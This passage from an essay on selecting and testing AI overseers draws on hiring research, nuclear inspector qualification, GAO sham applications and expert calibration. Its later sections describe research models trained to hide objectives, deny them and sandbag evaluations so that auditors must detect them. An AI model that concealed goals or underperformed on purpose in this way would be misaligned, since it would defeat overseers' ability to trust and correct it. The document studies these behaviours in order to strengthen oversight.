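These chances are not far above 50%, but a modest coefficient is more useful when there are many applicants for each post. Suppose 100 people apply for 10 posts at an AI institute. On average, each applicant would find 50 of the 100 defects in a set of safety tests, with a standard deviation of 10. The 10 who did best in a structured interview with a validity of 0.42 would find about 57 on average. The 10 with the most years of experience would find about 51, and the 10 chosen by a perfect selection method would find about 67.

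### What each method can and cannot predict

Structured interviews have the highest average validity, but their validity varies widely between settings. Sackett and colleagues estimate that the middle 80% of values run from 0.18 to 0.66. A poor structured interview may therefore be no better than an ordinary conversation. It might be useful to ask candidates for AI oversight roles to describe a time when they found a flaw that colleagues had missed. Interviewers could then score how the candidates noticed the flaw and checked that it was real.

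Job-knowledge tests and work samples suit people who already know the work, as most hires at AI testing institutes do. They are less useful for an agency that trains beginners, as the FDIC does with bank examiners. Cognitive tests may help more there, because they predict how well people learn. But researchers have not yet checked whether the evidence on learning contains the error that inflated older estimates of how well tests predict job performance.

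A work sample also shows what people can do when they are trying hard and know that someone is watching, but overseers need to stay alert for much longer than a work sample lasts. An evaluator who spots a flaw in a two-hour exercise could still miss one in the third week of reading monitoring logs.

The 0.31 for cognitive tests comes from twentieth-century data, and *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) puts the figure at 0.22 in studies from this century. Cognitive tests also add little when an employer already uses several other methods. Sackett and colleagues calculated that six methods combined, including a structured interview and a cognitive test, would have a validity of 0.61, compared with 0.56 without the cognitive test.

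Experience before hiring predicts very little about job performance. In *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience*, Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.06 between the two, across 44 samples with 11,785 people. They caution employers against selecting people on common measures of experience. This doesn't contradict the studies of factory auditors and federal managers, in which experience was associated with better results, because those studies measured time in the same organisation rather than experience before joining it.

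### Why the older estimates were higher

The older estimates were mostly too high because of how researchers corrected for range restriction. Usually only studies that tested applicants have the figures needed for this correction. In many of those studies, the employer had used the test to choose whom to hire, which considerably narrows the spread of scores among those hired. Researchers applied the average correction from the applicant studies to all the others.

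But about 80% of the studies tested people who already had the job. Their employers had rarely used the test being studied to hire them, so the spread of scores had probably narrowed much less. Applying the large correction to these studies overstated the test's validity.

The size of the correction greatly affects the estimated validity. For the data behind the older estimate for cognitive tests, an early analysis put the spread of scores among employees at 67% of the spread among applicants. Sackett and colleagues, drawing on a later reanalysis, put it at 86%. If a test correlates 0.25 with performance among employees, the first figure implies a correlation of about 0.36 among applicants, and the second about 0.29.

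Critics replied that studies of existing employees can suffer from just as much range restriction. In *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, Sackett and colleagues accept that this can happen but consider it uncommon. It would generally require an employer to hire no more than about a tenth of applicants, using a method that correlated above 0.7 with the test. AI institutes could well be among the exceptions, since they may hire a small share of applicants and choose them largely for technical knowledge. In a separate reply, *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, Sackett and colleagues endorse correcting for range restriction when the necessary information exists.

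Sackett and colleagues also acknowledge that their conclusions apply only to supervisors' ratings of overall job performance. This is a serious limitation for oversight because supervisors rarely know which defects an overseer missed, and they could give high ratings to people who write clearly and finish on time. The example of the 10 posts may therefore overstate or understate how much an interview would improve detection.

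### Exams for Brazilian judges and American customs staff

Public bodies often use exams to stop officials from giving jobs to friends or political allies. Two studies examined whether such exams also improve the work.

Brazilian state judges win their posts in contests that often attract more than 100 candidates per place. Since 2009, a multiple-choice exam has counted for 10% of the final score, a written exam for 30%, writing judgments in hypothetical cases for 30% and an oral exam for 20%. The remaining 10% is for career and academic achievements such as professorships, advanced degrees and publications.

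Dahis, Schiavon and Scot (2021), in *Selecting Top Bureaucrats*, compared the exam results of more than 2,800 judges with the number of cases each judge decided between 2009 and 2015. After adjusting for differences between courts and months, they found that judges in the top fifth of their exam cohort decided about 21% more cases than those in the bottom fifth. The gap was similar when they compared only judges working in the same court in the same month.

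Among 619 judges with separate grades for each part of the exam, only the grade for writing a judgment in a civil case clearly predicted output. This only weakly supports tests that resemble the job, because the estimated effect of the matching exercise in criminal law was less than half as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Points for degrees and publications had no clear link with output either.

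The number of cases a judge decides measures speed, and a fast judge could be careless. Dahis and colleagues had no systematic data on how often higher courts overturned decisions, but they found that faster judges held more hearings, so these judges apparently weren't saving time by skipping them. Speed would be a worse measure for AI overseers, who can finish a review quickly by not following up on anything suspicious.

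The study may also understate how well the exam works, because it covers only people who passed. Among them, a final grade one standard deviation higher went with output only 0.07 standard deviations higher. But if the exam selects the top 1% of candidates, the spread of their scores will be only about 31% of the spread among all candidates. Correcting for this restricted range raises the correlation from 0.07 among judges to about 0.22 among applicants. The correction assumes that the same straight-line relationship holds for the weakest candidates, which nobody can check because they never became judges.

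In the United States, the Pendleton Act of 1883 introduced exams for some jobs in customs districts with at least 50 employees. *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance* (Moreira and Pérez, 2021) compared these districts with smaller ones before and after the change. New recruits to jobs that required an exam became 9 percentage points more likely to come from a professional occupation and 11 points less likely to come from an unskilled one. Staff turnover over two years fell by 27%.

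Yet the districts did not collect more revenue for each dollar they spent. One likely reason is that the law exempted low-paid jobs, and the share of staff in those jobs nearly doubled. It also exempted the collectors, who ran the districts and whose quality seems to have affected the results. The exams may still have improved something the researchers could not measure, such as how accurately staff applied the tariff laws.

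An AI oversight body could repeat this mistake by testing its junior evaluators carefully while ministers appointed its leaders, or by giving the hardest work to contractors who had taken no test. Whoever decides a report's conclusions should face a selection process at least as demanding as the one for the people who run the tests.

### Whether experts can recognise the best experts

Many expert panels choose members partly by reputation. In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues tested whether reputation predicts accuracy. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 experts in fields such as medicine, animal health and ecology. Participants briefly described their backgrounds, then privately rated how well they expected themselves and everyone else to do on factual questions from their field. Each group answered five to ten questions, discussed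 the answers and answered again.

People largely agreed on who the leading experts were, even in groups where most had just met. Correlations between experts' self-ratings and their colleagues' ratings of them ranged from about 0.68 to 0.94. Experts with more years of experience got higher ratings in every workshop.

None of the correlations between these ratings and accuracy was statistically significant. But each group had at most 25 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Averaged across the six workshops, higher-rated experts tended to be slightly more accurate, with a correlation of about 0.17 before the discussion and 0.21 after it. Reputation may therefore predict accuracy slightly, though much less than the participants believed.

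Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to identify the most accurate people is to test them. They also found that a group's average answer after discussion was usually about as accurate as, or more accurate than, the answer its most highly regarded member had given beforehand. A body that cannot tell which of its experts is best could therefore collect separate judgements from several of them, let them discuss their reasons and then ask again.

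A later study of 76 participants, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, also found no clear differences in accuracy by title, employer or age. People who had published at least one paper or technical report were somewhat better calibrated: their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. Publications may therefore be some evidence of good judgement, even if they don't identify the most accurate person.

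### Credentials and written tests in AI

None of these studies examined the selection of AI overseers, and none measured the share of real defects that people found. Applying their results to AI oversight means assuming that what predicts good work in ordinary jobs also predicts it in a new job where good work is harder to recognise. A single institute would probably have too few staff to establish whether that assumption is true.

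Doctorates, publications and several years at a leading AI company are attractive requirements because they are easy to check. The EU's Scientific Panel, for example, asks for a doctorate or equivalent experience. Evidence from other fields suggests that such credentials are only weakly related to how well people find defects. Most of those studies compare people who were already qualified, so credentials may still be useful for excluding people who know nothing about the subject.

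Time at a leading AI company is particularly hard to interpret. One former employee may have spent three years designing tests for dangerous capabilities, while another made the company's chatbot respond faster. An oversight body would learn more by asking what the candidate did and then giving them a similar task.

Written tests can measure knowledge more directly, but in AI they will go out of date quickly. An exam from a few years ago might have asked little about how to tell whether a model has detected that it is being tested, which is now a central problem. Each time examiners rewrite a test, they lose some of the evidence that it predicts performance. They could keep a stable section on lasting subjects, such as sampling and how to judge evidence, and have experts replace a short section on current methods every few months.

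ISACA, a professional association for technology auditors, offers a certificate called Advanced in AI Audit. According to ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?*, the exam has 90 questions, with 33% on governance and risk, 46% on AI operations and 21% on audit tools and techniques. The training provider Digicomp says the questions are multiple-choice and candidates have two and a half hours to finish.

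The exam mostly covers how an organisation manages its use of AI. Candidates must know how to evaluate the organisation's policies, data governance, suppliers, security and response to incidents. Only one of the 17 listed topics is testing techniques for AI. When the certificate launched, ISACA limited it to people who already held certain audit or accounting qualifications, and in a brochure it also asked for "some technical experience with AI systems." ISACA has since updated the prerequisites.

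This certificate would therefore be better evidence that someone can do the procedural checks in an Illinois audit than that they can judge the quality of a safety test. A multiple-choice exam also supplies the possible answers, but an overseer often has to notice a problem that nobody has mentioned.

### Questioning people about a specific system

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose a different kind of exam, for developers' own staff. They worry that AI now writes so much of the developers' code that the people who approve it no longer understand it. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model, study it, and then spend up to about 90 minutes questioning the people responsible for it.

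The staff could use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They would have to explain how the work was designed, why they made the main choices and how it can fail. They would not have to explain a model's inner workings beyond what the field understands. Each important question would need an answer from only one member of the team. If the team failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until the problem was fixed, though the team could appeal.

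The same method could test overseers. After an evaluator reviews a developer's safety report, two independent experts could ask which result would most change the conclusion if it were wrong, how the evaluator checked it and what the developer left untested. An evaluator who relied on an AI summary would probably struggle with the follow-up questions. Detecting this reliance matters because overseers increasingly need AI to get through the evidence, as METR's investigators did at OpenAI.

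Questions about a specific system are also harder to prepare for than questions from a published syllabus, and they are as current as the system itself. When hiring, an institute could give every candidate the same redacted safety report and a day to study it, then ask them all the same questions before any follow-ups. This would combine a work sample with a structured interview, though nobody has measured how well the combination predicts an overseer's performance.

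Bodkin and colleagues' sampling calculations could help with checks after hiring. Suppose an auditor has signed many findings but does not properly understand a quarter of them. Examiners who question the auditor about nine findings chosen at random have at least a 90% chance of discovering one that the auditor cannot explain. If the auditor misunderstood only 5%, they would need to ask about 45 for the same chance. Both figures assume that the misunderstandings are unrelated and that the examiners recognise every one.

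That last assumption may be the hardest to meet, because the examiners must understand the system at least as well as the person they are questioning. In frontier AI, many of the people who understand a system that well work for its developer. An oversight body could borrow examiners from another country's institute, or ask the developer's engineers to check facts but not grade the answers.

Confident speakers may also do better than they deserve. Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to allow for anxiety and language difficulties, and to judge understanding rather than fluency. Fixed scoring criteria would help, as would having each examiner record a grade before the group discussion.

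Even a fair examiner mainly learns whether someone understands the evidence they have already looked at. A comprehension audit, like a nuclear qualification board, tests reasoning about a problem more than the ability to notice one. An evaluator could explain every page of a safety report perfectly and still have missed the defect in it. Only a test with planted defects would reliably show whether an evaluator misses them.

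## Testing overseers on problems with known answers

In a known-answer test, the organisers plant defects or use items whose defects they have already confirmed, so they can count the defects each overseer finds and misses. Interviews and exams can only predict these results.

### Setting a pass mark

The organisers collect items such as pieces of pipe, safety reports or AI models. Some contain a known defect and the rest are sound. The candidates don't know which are which, and ideally neither does anyone they deal with during the test. Candidates work with their usual tools and a realistic time limit. The organisers then count the defects each candidate found and the sound items each one wrongly reported as defective, and compare both numbers with pass marks set beforehand. Candidates who pass take a new version of the test every few years.

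The test needs sound items because someone who reports every item as defective will find every defect.

Luck can pass a weak candidate or fail a good one. Suppose the test contains M defects, the pass mark is C, and the candidate has a probability d of finding each defect. The chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ [M! / (k!(M − k)!)] · d^k · (1 − d)^(M − k), summed from k = C to k = M

For example, a candidate who finds half of all defects has about a 5% chance of passing a test that requires finding at least 8 out of 10. Of the 1,024 equally likely patterns of hits and misses, 45 have 8 hits, 10 have 9 and 1 has 10.

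| Defects needed to pass | Candidate who finds 50% | Candidate who finds 80% | Candidate who finds 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 19% | 74% | 98% |
| 5 of 5 | 3% | 33% | 77% |
| 8 of 10 | 5% | 68% | 99% |
| 14 of 20 | 6% | 91% | Almost 100% |

A test with only five defects has no good pass mark. Requiring four lets through nearly a fifth of the candidates who find half of defects on average, while requiring all five fails two-thirds of those who find 80%. A 20-defect test passes most of the stronger group and still fails nearly all of the weaker one.

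False alarms need their own limit. Suppose the test also has 20 sound items, and candidates may wrongly report at most 3 of them as defective. A candidate with a false alarm rate of 10% will stay within the limit 87% of the time, while one with a rate of 30% will do so only 11% of the time. If hits and false alarms are unrelated, a candidate who finds 80% of defects and has a 10% false alarm rate will pass both parts of the test, with its 20 defects and 20 sound items, about 79% of the time.

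Retakes help both good and weak candidates. Allowing three attempts at the 8-out-of-10 test raises the chance of passing from 68% to 97% for someone who finds 80% of defects, and from 5% to 16% for someone who finds half.

A score is also a rough measurement. If a candidate finds 8 of 10 defects, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate runs from about 44% to 97%. A test of this size can exclude people who are clearly unsuitable, but it can't show that someone who scored 9 is better than someone who scored 8. Even if a candidate finds 80 of 100 defects, the interval runs from 71% to 87%.

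The formula assumes that all the defects are equally hard to find. Suppose instead that a candidate always finds 8 of the 10 and never finds the other 2. This candidate also finds 80%, but will pass every time. If the organisers replace one of the easy defects with another hard one, the same candidate will always fail. The choice of defects can therefore matter as much as the pass mark.

### Ultrasonic inspectors at nuclear plants

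The best precedent comes from technicians who use ultrasound to look for cracks in reactor vessels and pipes. They work for plants and contractors, not for the regulator, but like overseers of AI, they have to find defects that nobody has pointed out. Until the late 1980s the American industry relied on detailed rules from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) for how to carry out each inspection.

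Trials on steel with known flaws showed that following these rules was not enough. In one trial, part of the international Programme for the Inspection of Steel Components (PISC), 50 teams from 15 countries examined four steel assemblies containing 120 defects. The organisers then cut the assemblies open to see what was inside. Crutzen reports in *The major results of the PISCII Round Robin test* that teams using specially developed procedures had nearly perfect results, while those using ASME-type procedures did worse. Better results generally took more time and highly qualified people to interpret the signals. But one team that did such inspections up to 20 times a year scanned an assembly in less than an hour and still did well, which suggests that regular practice can save a lot of time.

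Teams using ASME-type procedures also found more defects when they reported echoes down to 20% of a reference level instead of 50%. But the lower threshold can pick up many marks left over from manufacturing. A higher detection rate may therefore mean only that an inspector reports more readily, which is another reason to count false alarms.

PISC was one of several reasons for changing the rules, according to NRC's *The Technical Basis Supporting ASME Code, Section XI, Appendix VIII*. Inspectors at working plants had missed cracks large enough to leak. The NRC reported that in an American trial with seven field teams, the teams' estimates of crack depth bore little relation to the true depth. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory then trained teams in an improved procedure, but blind tests afterwards found little improvement. Since neither detailed rules nor this training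 had made inspections reliable, the industry decided to require inspectors to demonstrate that they could find cracks. ASME published its blind tests in 1989.

The designers considered measuring each inspector's detection rate precisely, but this would have required too many expensive specimens. They settled for a short screening test and assumed that candidates would already have training and field experience. The NRC warns that the test needs to be harder if anyone can take it, because a larger share of those who pass will have done so by luck.

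Detection did improve. NRC's *A Comparison of Three Round Robin Studies on ISI Reliability* found that teams inspecting stainless steel piping did worst in the 1981–82 trial, better in 1986 and best in 1989–90. Candidates in the ASME tests up to 2001 did better still. The NRC shows the change as curves rather than as single detection rates for before and after, because large cracks are easier to find than small ones. Cumblidge and D'Agostino, in *Calculating Inspector Probability of Detection Using Performance Demonstration Program Pass Rates*, estimate that inspectors who have passed find about 75% to 85% of cracks in laboratory conditions. They consider this estimate conservative.

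Excluding weak inspectors probably explains only a small part of the improvement. In the NRC's comparison, ASME candidates as a whole, including those who failed, did better than the teams in the earlier trials. For one type of crack, Cumblidge and D'Agostino calculated that screening raised the average detection rate by at most about 5 percentage points. Procedures and equipment also had to pass, which may have mattered more. Inspectors may also have prepared harder for a test they could fail. A test for AI auditors could therefore be worthwhile even if it excluded few of them.

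Between 2011 and 2014, 48% to 82% of inspectors passed on their first attempt, depending on the test. They could try three times a year, and 73% to 100% eventually passed.

A pass rate alone is weak evidence of how skill varies within a group. If half the candidates pass an 8-out-of-10 test, they might all find about 74% of cracks, or half of them might find everything and the other half nothing. Retakes help to distinguish these cases. After three attempts, about 88% of the evenly skilled group would have passed at least once, compared with 50% of the divided group. The real results fell between these extremes.

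Inspectors who look for one type of stress crack have to requalify every three years. Only 57% of those using manual equipment passed on their first attempt, compared with 63% of new candidates, even though earlier testing should have screened out the weakest inspectors. One failure is weak evidence that an inspector's earlier work was bad, because an inspector who finds 80% of cracks will fail a test that requires finding 8 out of 10 about a third of the time. Cumblidge and D'Agostino conclude that the results do not raise a safety concern, though they also suggest that inspectors were at best maintaining their skills between tests.

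Sending a second inspector may help less than expected, because both may miss the same cracks. In the three piping trials, the NRC found that some cracks were much harder to detect than others, and concluded that repeated inspections would be of limited use. In a later NRC trial, teams' performance varied greatly even in less challenging conditions, which supports testing the teams themselves.

Good laboratory results do not guarantee good work at a plant. At the North Anna plant, inspectors missed five cracks in a weld, and workers found them only while preparing to reinforce the weld. The NRC blames several problems, including the design of the ultrasonic probe and manual inspection.

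### Sham applications to a regulator

A covert test shows how people work when they don't know they are being tested. In 2007, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office tested how regulators license companies to buy equipment containing radioactive material, which terrorists could use in a dirty bomb. The investigators invented two companies and sent nearly identical applications to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and a state regulator (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007, *Nuclear Security*).

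An NRC examiner called nine days later about problems with the paperwork. Among other things, the company had to promise to return its equipment to its office between jobs. The investigators made the promise, although the company had no office. The licence arrived about four weeks after they applied. They altered the licence to remove the limit on quantity, and two suppliers offered to sell them the equipment. The state examiner planned to visit the company before granting a licence, so the investigators withdrew their application to the state.

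The NRC's guidance listed 12 ways to check whether an applicant was genuine, but examiners could skip them if they saw no reason to be suspicious, so an applicant who prepared a convincing fraud could avoid them.

The NRC suspended its licensing programme after the test and later told officials to visit all unknown applicants. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes a later test, in which GAO invented three companies and rented an empty space for each. In two cases, officials looked closely enough during their visits to stop the application. In the third, the official accepted the investigators' assurances and the company got a licence. The procedure had improved since 2007, but whether it worked still depended on the official carrying it out.

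For a 2022 report, GAO used counterfeit licences to order radioactive material from vendors. Two orders succeeded and a third failed because someone recognised the forgery, according to NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*. The exercise mainly tested the vendors, so we can't combine it with the earlier tests to judge whether licensing officials were improving.

Three applications are too few to estimate how often officials would catch a fraud. Officials stopped two of the three, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%. GAO also sent in only sham applications, so an official who refused every application would have had a perfect score.

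A similar test could show whether California's Government Operations Agency can tell a good AI evaluator from a bad one. Once the agency starts designating IVOs, the state's own auditors could submit two applications, one from an invented firm that makes impressive claims but cannot test a model, and one that experienced evaluators prepared under another name. If the agency approved the first and rejected the second, the legislature would know it had a serious problem.

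### Weighting experts by their accuracy

Overseers also make judgements that are hard to mark as right or wrong. A panel might have to estimate the chance that a model would help someone build a weapon, and the true answer may never be known. The statistician Roger Cooke developed a method, called the classical model, that weights each expert's estimate by their performance on questions with known answers.

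The experts answer the real questions and also calibration questions, which come from their own field and have answers the organisers can check. For each question, an expert typically gives a best estimate and a range. The organisers then score whether the ranges contain the true values as often as they should, and how narrow they are. Suppose an expert gives 20 ranges and is 90% confident in each. About 18 should contain the true value. If only 10 do, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, since a well-calibrated expert would do that badly less than once in 100,000 times. When the organisers combine the panel's answers to the real questions, they give more weight to experts who scored well.

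Experts do surprisingly badly on calibration questions. *Expert Elicitation*, by Colson and Cooke, reports that fewer than a third of individual experts were statistically accurate across 33 studies between 2006 and early 2015. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* found that weighting experts by their scores produced better results than treating them equally in all but one of the studies. But this comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result, which favours weighting. Checking the combined answers to the real questions would be better, but researchers rarely learn the true values. They can instead set the weights using some of the calibration questions and test them on the rest.

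Some experts seem to be consistently more accurate than others, not just luckier. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, extended the data to 49 studies and randomly scrambled the panels to test whether luck could explain the differences between experts. The scrambled panels differed less in performance than the real ones. This supports Burgman and colleagues' advice to test experts instead of trusting their reputations.

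The EU's AI Office could test its Scientific Panel this way by asking members to predict the results of evaluations that testers have completed but not yet published. It could then use the scores when members disagree about a risk. The test would need enough questions to distinguish skill from luck, and they would have to be similar enough to the questions the panel actually faces for the scores to be relevant.

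### AI models with planted defects

AI researchers have begun to run known-answer tests. They train a model to misbehave in a particular way and to conceal it, then ask auditors to find the problem.

In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, four teams looked for a hidden objective in a model that the researchers had trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. Three of the teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This shows that skilled people can find a hidden objective at least some of the time. But four results on one model are too few to separate the effect of the teams' skill from that of their access and tools, and the same people can't take the test again because they know the answer.

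Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a much larger set. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to implant each behaviour and two to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models. To keep the auditor's skill constant, they used the same AI agent and changed only its tools. The agent examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each time, it made ten guesses and succeeded if any guess was right.

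| What the agent could do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Hold ordinary conversations with the model | 35.5% |
| Also have the model continue a piece of text outside a conversation | About 35% |
| The same, with a second AI writing varied texts for it to continue | 58% |
| Hold conversations and adjust the model's inner workings to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The agent could have the model continue a text, but this didn't improve its results until it also had help using the method. In two-thirds of the runs without help, the agent never tried the method. Access is therefore of little use to an auditor who doesn't know what to do with it, and an experiment that gives better access to more skilled teams can't separate the effects of access and skill.

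The tool for making models more honest did harm because the models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. In other runs the agent had the evidence but misread it. Summaries of conversations with one model described its growing enthusiasm, which was its hidden behaviour, but the agent mistook this for flattery. The inspectors at Davis-Besse made a similar mistake when they saw the boric acid but did not recognise what it meant.

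The agent's success also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across tools, it found the hidden behaviour 51% of the time in the easiest group of models and 22% in the hardest. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that is now out of date, so an agent running on a newer model might do better.

AuditBench was designed to compare tools and would need changes before it could test overseers. Every model in it has a hidden behaviour, so it can't measure false alarms. It also doesn't penalise the agent for nine wrong guesses.

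Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) did include sound models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Auditors looked for models that deliberately did worse on tests than they could, which might hide a dangerous ability. The exercise involved Britain's AI Security Institute. One team of three or four people prepared five models. Two underperformed on purpose, and the other three were sound but had odd habits meant to mislead the auditors. A second team of the same size had 160 person-hours to tell them apart.

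The auditors classified only one model correctly. They missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three sound ones as underperforming. After another 80 person-hours, in which they could also train the models, they got two right.

Tossing a coin for each model would give 2.5 correct answers on average, but it would give one or none about 19% of the time, so the first score doesn't show that the auditors' methods were worse than guessing. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate detection rates from a single team and ten models, including five from a practice round. The people who made the models were trying to defeat the auditors, as a dishonest developer might. Defects that arise by accident may be easier to find.

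The false accusations matter as much as the missed model. An audit body that wrongly accused three developers out of three would soon lose credibility, and developers would have good reason to ignore it even when it was right. The result also suggests that a hiring test using models this difficult would fail nearly everyone, including people worth hiring.

National AI institutes could use a shared set of such models to check their own work. They could find out which institute was right when two disagreed about a model, and whether both had missed the same problem when they agreed.

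### A test for an AI audit team

A realistic test could use an invented developer with its own models, safety report and staff. The whole team of overseers would have two weeks to audit the developer, using the AI tools they normally use, and would then write a report.

| Part | Planted problems | Sound items | How to score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | 3 with a hidden behaviour | 3, some with odd but harmless habits | One answer per model, with evidence |
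| Safety report with 40 numbered claims | 20 claims that the evidence does not support | 20 claims that it does | At least 14 flaws found and at most 3 sound claims wrongly challenged |
| Interviews with six staff | 5 facts that staff reveal only if asked | 2 staff with nothing to hide | Two people mark the recordings separately |

**Models** take the most time to examine. The British exercise allowed 240 person-hours for five models, or 48 each. At that rate, a team of four would need about six weeks for 20 models, but less than two weeks for six. Three defects are too few for a reliable pass mark, so the organisers should use this part mainly to see how a team works. They should also combine the results of many teams to learn which defects auditors tend to miss. Unlike the agent in AuditBench, the team could submit only one answer per model.

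**Documents.** The safety report supplies enough test items to set a proper pass mark, at much lower cost. Its flaws should resemble those that real reviewers have found. For example, the company might have counted a missing survey answer as a "no," multiplied the failure rates of two safeguards that are likely to fail together, quoted a test result from an older version of the model, or given the model ten minutes for a task that the company's records show takes an hour. A team that finds 80% of such flaws and wrongly challenges 10% of sound claims would pass about 79% of the time. A team that finds only half the flaws would pass about 5% of the time, and one that finds 80% but challenges 30% of sound claims would pass about 10% of the time.

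**Interviews.** Former AI company employees could play the staff, each with a written brief. The monitoring manager, for instance, might know that the monitoring system failed for three weeks in the spring. If the auditors ask whether the company monitors its models, the manager will truthfully say yes, and will mention the failure only if they ask about interruptions. The organisers should also spread one problem across the report, the models and the interviews. The report could claim that one of the six models never deletes files without permission, when in fact it does and an engineer has complained about it. A team whose specialists don't talk to each other might find all the evidence without connecting it.

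Before the final report is due, the company's managers should object to two of the team's findings, one correct and one mistaken. If the team has made no mistakes, the organisers can supply a mistaken finding and attribute it to an invented colleague. A good team will defend the correct finding with evidence and withdraw the mistaken one. Experienced inspectors should be better at this, so the test would measure more than technical knowledge.

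The organisers should first try the test on experienced evaluators and on able people who have never audited a model. If both groups do equally well, the test isn't measuring auditing expertise. The organisers could also separate the effect of access from that of skill by giving each team full access to three of the models, chosen at random, and letting it only have ordinary conversations with the other three.

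A pass should apply to the team as it was when it took the test. If the only member who understands computer security leaves, the team should take the relevant parts again.

### When test results may mislead

Planted defects may be easier or harder to find than real ones. Most of the defects in the PISC trial were artificial, so its organisers compared the echoes from some of them with echoes from real cracks. Crutzen reports that the smooth artificial cracks with sharp edges matched real cracks well and were also the hardest to find. Rougher ones had unrealistic tips, so a test using only those could have made inspectors look better than they were. One of the American tests uses welds with real cracks, taken from reactors. AI developers could similarly lend organisers early versions of models in which they found a serious fault during training.

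Without such models, organisers have to rely on artificial ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model in one narrow behaviour may leave traces that make it easier to audit than a model whose problems developed more gradually. Their models also kept any faults of the original model, so an auditor might find a real problem that nobody had planted. Organisers should investigate unexpected findings before counting them as false alarms.

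Test answers can also leak. The AuditBench models are public, which makes them useful for research and practice but unsuitable for a hiring test. Candidates could look up the answers, and AI tools may have learned them in training. An oversight body would need a private collection and have to replace part of it for each round, keeping a few old items to compare difficulty between rounds.

Defects are also much more common in a test than in most real work. Suppose an auditor finds 80% of flawed claims and wrongly challenges 10% of sound ones. In a test with 20 of each, the auditor would report 16 real flaws and 2 false ones. In a real audit where only 20 of 1,000 claims were flawed, the same auditor would report 16 real flaws and 98 false ones. A false alarm rate that looks acceptable in a test could therefore fill an audit report with false findings unless someone checks each finding first.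 Candidates who know that half the items are defective will probably also look harder than they would in a real audit.

Candidates in a test also want to report what they find because that is how they pass, but in a real audit, doing so might lose them a client. The auditors who reported false readings in Gujarat could easily have passed a test of measurement.

A regulator could test both an auditor's ability to find flaws and its willingness to report them by planting a flaw in a real audit. With the developer's agreement, the regulator could insert a flawed test result into the documents the auditor receives, then compare the auditor's working papers with the final report. If the flaw appeared in neither, the auditor had probably missed it. If it appeared only in the working papers, the auditor had noticed it and left it out of the report. The regulator would have to reveal the planted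 flaw before anybody relied on the audit. It would also have to ensure that very few people at the developer knew about the flaw, because a developer that wanted to keep a lenient auditor could warn the auditor.
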